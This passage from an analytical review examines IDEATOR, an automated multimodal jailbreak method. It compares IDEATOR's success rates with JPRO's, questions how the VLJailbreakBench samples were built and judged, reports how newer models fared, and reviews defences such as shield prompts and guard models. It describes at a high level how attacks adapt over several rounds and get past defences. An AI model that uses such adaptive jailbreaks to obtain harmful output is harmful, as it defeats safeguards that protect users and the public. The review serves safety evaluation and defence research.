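Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of this comparison because such attacks transfer poorly. The UMK paper lists poor transfer as a limitation of UMK and attributes it to differences between models in design, weights and the way they divide text into tokens. Qi and colleagues' results for VAJM are more mixed. They gave models the openings of toxic passages to continue and scored the results with an automatic detector. Their best MiniGPT-4 image raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2%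 to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. We can't compare these figures directly with IDEATOR's success rates, but the image was clearly much less effective on LLaVA, which contains a different language model. A plausible reason IDEATOR's texts and pictures transfer better is that any capable VLM can interpret their meaning.

Transfer appears to be harder between newer models. Zhou and colleagues took the most effective attacks from their method, JPRO, and transferred them among GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. Success rates ranged from 39.6% to 62.8%. On GPT-4o, transferred attacks succeeded on 41% to 44% of goals, compared with 61% for attacks that JPRO developed against GPT-4o itself.

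### An independent comparison

Zhou and colleagues also ran IDEATOR itself, which provides a check on the method from outside Wang's group. They used the official implementation of each attack and GPT-4.1 as the attacker model throughout. They took their goals from RedTeam-2K, which has 2,000 harmful questions, and HarmBench, which has 200 harmful behaviours. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The plain request in the table is the original text with a blank image.

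| Target | RedTeam-2K: plain request | RedTeam-2K: IDEATOR | RedTeam-2K: JPRO | HarmBench: plain request | HarmBench: IDEATOR | HarmBench: JPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.30% | 60.85% | 75.50% | 1.50% | 53.00% | 71.50% |
| InternVL2.5 | 7.75% | 57.75% | 73.20% | 7.00% | 46.50% | 74.50% |
| GPT-4o | 3.70% | 51.35% | 60.95% | 2.00% | 49.50% | 65.50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.10% | 63.45% | 73.40% | 8.00% | 68.50% | 75.50% |
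| GPT-4.1 | 3.65% | 54.00% | 67.45% | 2.50% | 58.50% | 66.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25% | 56.75% | 65.45% | 0.50% | 61.00% | 67.00% |

IDEATOR's success rates are well below 94%, but the targets, goals, attacker and judge all differ, so we can't tell which of them caused the drop. The results are still strong evidence that the method works beyond MiniGPT-4. These models gave fully harmful answers to at most 8% of plain requests, and IDEATOR raised that to between 46.5% and 68.5%. It also did better than the five other published attacks in the comparison on every target and both collections. The best of those five reached 23.2% against GPT-4o on RedTeam-2K, less than half of IDEATOR's rate.

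JPRO leads IDEATOR in every comparison, by 13 percentage points on average. On RedTeam-2K the leads are too large to be due to chance. HarmBench is smaller, so JPRO's leads there of six to eight points on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini could be due to chance.

JPRO's lead may come from a larger query budget. JPRO follows up to five plans for seven rounds each, or 35 queries before any restarts. The appendix's description of IDEATOR gives no query budget, but if Zhou and colleagues kept the published setting, IDEATOR had at most 21. They also tested JPRO with different budgets on GPT-4o and RedTeam-2K, where IDEATOR succeeded on 51.35% of goals. JPRO succeeded on 42.35% with five plans of four rounds (20 queries) and on 37.90% with seven plans of three rounds (21 queries). It came close to IDEATOR's rate, with 51.10%, only when it had 30 queries. At equal budgets, IDEATOR may therefore be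 the stronger method on this target.

The choice of judge also favours JPRO. GPT-4o provides the scores and advice in JPRO's loop and also judges whether the attack succeeded. IDEATOR has no judge in its loop, so it cannot adapt its attacks to GPT-4o's scoring.

Zhou and colleagues explain JPRO's advantage differently. They say IDEATOR states the harmful aim only in the first round, which makes later replies much less harmful. According to the IDEATOR paper, however, IDEATOR restates the goal in later rounds. The attacker could still drift from the goal, so later replies may still become less harmful, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how harmful IDEATOR's replies were in each round. The breadth-depth results also show little sign of such a decline on MiniGPT-4. With a single attempt per goal, allowing a second round added ten successes, and allowing a third added thirteen more.

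Zhou and colleagues' best evidence for their explanation comes from tests of JPRO without some of its feedback. JPRO's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 61.70% to 50.35% when the attacker received no guidance on whether replies were relevant and harmful. That is almost the same as IDEATOR's 51.35%, so this guidance could account for all of JPRO's lead on that target. The guidance may help by keeping the attacker focused on the goal, as Zhou and colleagues argue, or by fitting the attacks to GPT-4o's standards as a judge.

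## The benchmark built with IDEATOR, newer models and defences

IDEATOR writes new attacks every time it runs, so two models tested with it face different inputs. To compare models on the same inputs, Wang and colleagues published a fixed set of attacks that had already worked, VLJailbreakBench (called VLBreakBench in earlier versions and some later papers). A tester sends each image and its text to a model, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these samples that get a harmful reply. IDEATOR's own success rates are instead the share of harmful goals for which it finds a working attack.

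### How the benchmark was built

Google's Gemini wrote 20 harmful queries for each of 46 subcategories, which belong to 12 topics such as illegal activities, hate speech, privacy violations and health advice. GPT-4o and Llama 3 then removed the queries they classified as harmless, leaving 916 of the 920. IDEATOR turned these into a base set of 916 attacks and a challenge set of 2,738.

For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5 with a breadth of 5 and a depth of 2. The challenge set used a stronger attacker and a stronger target. Gemini 1.5 Pro attacked GPT-4o mini with a breadth and depth of 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking then took over to refine the attacks. For each query, Wang and colleagues kept one attack that had succeeded on the target for the base set and three for the challenge set, choosing at random if there were more.

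The size of the challenge set suggests that this filter was lenient. The set is only ten samples short of three per query, so nearly every query must have had at least three successes in at most nine attempts. When Zhou and colleagues ran IDEATOR against GPT-4o mini with a different attacker and a strict judge, it succeeded at least once on only 63% of the goals in one collection and 69% in the other. Wang and colleagues do not state how they judged success when filtering.

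### Results in February 2025

Wang and colleagues tested 11 VLMs on both sets, using the versions of the commercial models available in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking judged the replies.

| Model | Base set ASR | Challenge set ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% |
| GPT-4o | 8.52% | 46.31% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 7.97% | 47.95% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 14.85% | 50.22% |
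| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.77% | 55.25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.53% | 64.94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38% | 66.84% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.07% | 68.70% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.04% | 71.40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63% | 71.44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.85% | 72.21% |

Every model did worse on the challenge set, often much worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 10 of the 916 base samples but to 538 of the 2,738 challenge samples, or about one in five. Testing Claude only with attacks written by MiniGPT-4 would have made it seem almost immune.

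Claude's 19.65% also understates what an attacker could do with the saved samples. Most queries have three samples in the challenge set, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. Claude's 538 harmful answers came from between 180 and 538 different queries, so someone who tried every sample would have succeeded on between 20% and 59% of the queries. Wang and colleagues do not report the exact figure.

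The averages cover harms of very different seriousness, from help with cyberattacks to misleading advice about self-diagnosis. Political sensitivity, which includes political manipulation and the suppression of free speech, had the highest attack success rate for seven of the 11 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to 94% of the samples on this topic were judged harmful. Models and judges may differ on which political questions should be answered, so a high rate here is less alarming than the same rate on malware.

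The table also can't show how much the attacks contributed, because Wang and colleagues do not report how the 11 models answered the 916 queries without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs a separate series of tests, reports results with and without attacks. Across the systems it covers, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. Three of the systems gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests, so a high rate under attack does not always mean that the attack helped.

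### How selection and judging affect the scores

GPT-4o mini has the highest attack success rate on the challenge set, which Wang and colleagues expected because they had generated the set by attacking that model. It was one of the safer models on the base set, and the 57-point difference between its two rates is the largest in the table. Its last place on the challenge set is probably due in large part to how they selected the samples.

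The next largest difference, 51 points, is for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which helped write the challenge attacks. No other model's rates differ by more than 40 points. A model may be unusually vulnerable to attacks written in its own style, but the difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also helped write the attacks, is an unremarkable 38 points.

Gemini models wrote this benchmark's queries and challenge attacks. Three Gemini models were also among the 11 tested, and one of those three judged all the replies, including its own. A judge with the same standard of harm as a target may miss harm in that target's replies and make the target look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues read replies by hand in their experiments on MiniGPT-4, but they report no comparison between Gemini's judgements and a person's. This is a reason for caution about the Gemini rows in particular. It matters less for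 the gap between GPT-4o and Claude, which is large and doesn't involve a Gemini target.

GPT-4o mini also resisted 761 of the challenge samples, or 28%, although each of them should have succeeded against it once already. Chance could explain much of this. Suppose that each generated attack has its own probability p of succeeding whenever someone sends it. A filter that keeps attacks after one success will favour those with a high p, but it will also keep some that were lucky. The expected success rate of the surviving attacks on a second try is

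E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the attacks before filtering. If half of them worked 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, 60% would succeed at first, and the survivors would succeed 75% of the time on a second try. That is close to the 72% that Wang and colleagues measured. A stricter judge at the second stage, or an update to GPT-4o mini between the two tests, would have a similar effect.

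### Newer models

By January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had run the challenge set on five newer models for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*. Xingjun Ma, Yixu Wang and Yu-Gang Jiang worked on both this report and IDEATOR. The report gives safe rates, the share of replies that its judge classified as safe, so higher is better. It also includes results on MM-SafetyBench and part of JailbreakV-28K, which adapts jailbreak texts written for text-only models.

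| Model | VLJailbreakBench (challenge set) | JailbreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.54% | 98.33% | 94.84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.61% | 74.32% | 90.38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.57% | 86.17% | 89.94% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.65% | 76.04% | 85.32% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 41.72% | 55.56% | 78.75% |

The title and abstract of the revised version omit Doubao 1.8, a ByteDance model, though Ma and colleagues still list it on the report's project page.

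These rates may not be comparable with those in the 2025 table, because the two tests used different judges. Subtracting the 2026 rates from 100% gives GPT-5.2 an ASR of 1.46%, compared with 46.31% for GPT-4o in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro an ASR of 38.39%, compared with 64.94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the 2026 judge was Qwen3Guard, an open model built to classify text as safe or unsafe, and it may apply a different standard from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the 2025 judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against comparing results between its own releases, which used different models, prompts, attacks and evaluators. The problem is narrower here because the two VLJailbreakBench tests used the same samples, but a change of judge alone could move the rates by many points.

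Whether a reply counts as unsafe can depend on the standard used. In a test with image-and-text attacks, GPT-5.2 described the psychological tactics that phishing emails typically use, and Ma and colleagues present this reply as unsafe. A judge following the rules of MMJailBench, the newer benchmark by Wang and colleagues at Tongji University, might have passed it, because those rules do not count high-level discussion as a successful attack.

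Comparisons within the 2026 table are more reliable because the judge is the same throughout. Four of the five models had their lowest safe rate on VLJailbreakBench. For Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, that rate was almost 30 points below their rate on MM-SafetyBench. Some of the gap may come from MM-SafetyBench's milder goals, which include requests for legal and financial advice that a judge could accept as harmless. Still, attacks that IDEATOR generated against GPT-4o mini in early 2025 or before worked unmodified on other companies' models a year later.

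GPT-5.2 is the exception, with only 40 unsafe replies to 2,738 samples. Ma and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect strong safety from GPT-5.2 even against attackers that query the model and adapt. They did not test such attacks because generating images for them is slow and unstable. Their expectation goes well beyond the evidence, because resistance to 2,738 old attacks does not show how a model will respond to a new one written after seeing its refusals. The samples were also public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, although Ma and colleagues give no sign that OpenAI did. Their text-only tests also give reason for doubt, because GPT-5.2's worst-case safe rate there was 82%, and the attacks that succeeded included one that adapted over several turns.

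Cui and colleagues provide some evidence of how much adaptation matters on newer models. They tested MM-SafetyBench's ready-made pictures and IDEATOR on the same 1,680 harmful requests. The ready-made pictures succeeded on 3.69% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 9.46% of requests to ByteDance's Seed 2.0. IDEATOR, with three rounds per request and a recent attacker model, succeeded on 56.67% and 62.92%, respectively. Extra attempts account for part of the gap, and the results table contains at least one likely copying error (the figures for FigStep are identical on GPT-4o and Gemini in all 13 categories), but the gap is far too large for either to explain. Cui and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2, where the comparison would be most informative.

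Small changes to a saved sample can affect the result. *Adversarial Style Optimization* (2026) presents a method for editing the visual style of existing attack images while keeping their content recognisable. It reports success rates of 53.27% on Qwen3-VL and 52.28% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 with IDEATOR samples from the benchmark. In five repeated runs, the edited images outperformed the originals on both models by more than the variation between runs.

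The figure for Qwen3-VL is 14 points above the 39.43% of replies that Ma and colleagues found unsafe, but that gap does not measure the effect of style, because the judges differed and the paper does not state which part of the benchmark it used. Its experiments with MM-SafetyBench pictures are a better guide because they give the rates before and after editing. The success rate rose from 38.99% to 42.98% on Qwen3-VL and from 54.26% to 57.36% on GPT-4.1 mini, while random noise produced no consistent gain. A fixed benchmark thus misses some attacks that differ from its samples only in appearance, though the effect is modest.

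### A test against a shield prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested whether IDEATOR works against a defended model. They used AdaShield-S, which adds a shield prompt to the input, a fixed instruction to check the request and the image for harmful content before answering. It requires no retraining and no access to the model's weights, so anyone who deploys a model can use it. The table gives success rates without and with the defence.

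| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 69% → 37% | 44% → 6% | 11% → 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 66% → 37% | 46% → 5% | 29% → 27% |
| IDEATOR | 94% → 84% | 82% → 73% | 88% → 87% |

The clearest result in the table is on LLaVA, where AdaShield-S stopped nearly all the attacks that follow a fixed recipe but few of IDEATOR's. The InstructBLIP results are much less informative because the shield prompt did not work against any of the three attacks. InstructBLIP may not have followed the added instruction, in which case IDEATOR's one-point drop is not evidence that its attacks are hard to defend against.

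Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the choice of defence favours IDEATOR. AdaShield was designed for structure-based attacks such as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, so it is not surprising that it performs best against them. The test shows that a shield prompt of this kind is not enough, but a defence designed to counter IDEATOR might do better.

Because IDEATOR makes many attempts on each goal, its overall success rate could also understate the shield prompt's effect. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success. At least one of 21 independent attempts will then succeed 99% of the time. If a defence halves the chance to 10%, the overall rate falls only to 89%. A drop of ten points, like the one on MiniGPT-4, could therefore come from a defence that blocks half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Wang and colleagues do not report how many attempts they allowed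 in this test, or how often the shield prompt made the models refuse harmless requests.

### Other kinds of defence

A shield prompt is one of many ways to protect a VLM. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences and grouped them by when they act. Some, including AdaShield-S and guard models, change or screen the input before the VLM receives it. Guard models are separate classifiers that block requests they label as harmful. Output filters inspect the finished answer and block or rewrite it.

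The remaining defences act on the model itself. As the model generates its answer, CoCA compares the scores it gives to possible next tokens with and without a written safety instruction, then uses the difference to push the output in the safer direction. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe requests that include images. MiniGPT-4 lacked this kind of safety training with images.

Jia and colleagues' results show that a defence's success depends strongly on the attack, though IDEATOR is not among the 13 attacks they describe. On GPT-4o, AdaShield-S lowered FigStep's success rate from 9.67% to 1.27%. It lowered the rate for MML, which disguises harmful content by transforming it and has the model recover it, only from 56.60% to 37.93%. MLLM-Protector, an output filter, cut MML's rate to 0.27%, perhaps because the model's answer is no longer disguised. ShieldLM, also an output filter,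 had almost no effect on MML.

The attack in that comparison most like IDEATOR is probably HIMRD, which splits a harmful request between the text and the image. AdaShield-S lowered HIMRD's success rate on GPT-4o from 12.87% to 1.40%, so the defence can work on attacks other than those it was designed for. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning with VLGuard reduced HIMRD's rate from about 20% to about 1%. But HIMRD was much less successful than IDEATOR even without these defences, so the results may not carry over to IDEATOR.

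Direct tests of IDEATOR are less encouraging for defenders. Cui and colleagues found that its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 61.85% without a defence to 49.64% with the guard model LlavaGuard, 47.98% with AdaShield, 42.74% with VLMGuard-R1, which rewrites prompts, and 41.13% with the guard model Llama Guard 4. The attacker ran its usual loop with each defence in place, so it could respond to the refusals the defence caused. Llama Guard 4 did best, although it had barely affected three of the four attacks in Jia and colleagues' comparison. Jia and colleagues had used it to screen inputs, whereas Cui and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer also passed the guard, so where a developer places a guard model may matter as much as which one they choose.
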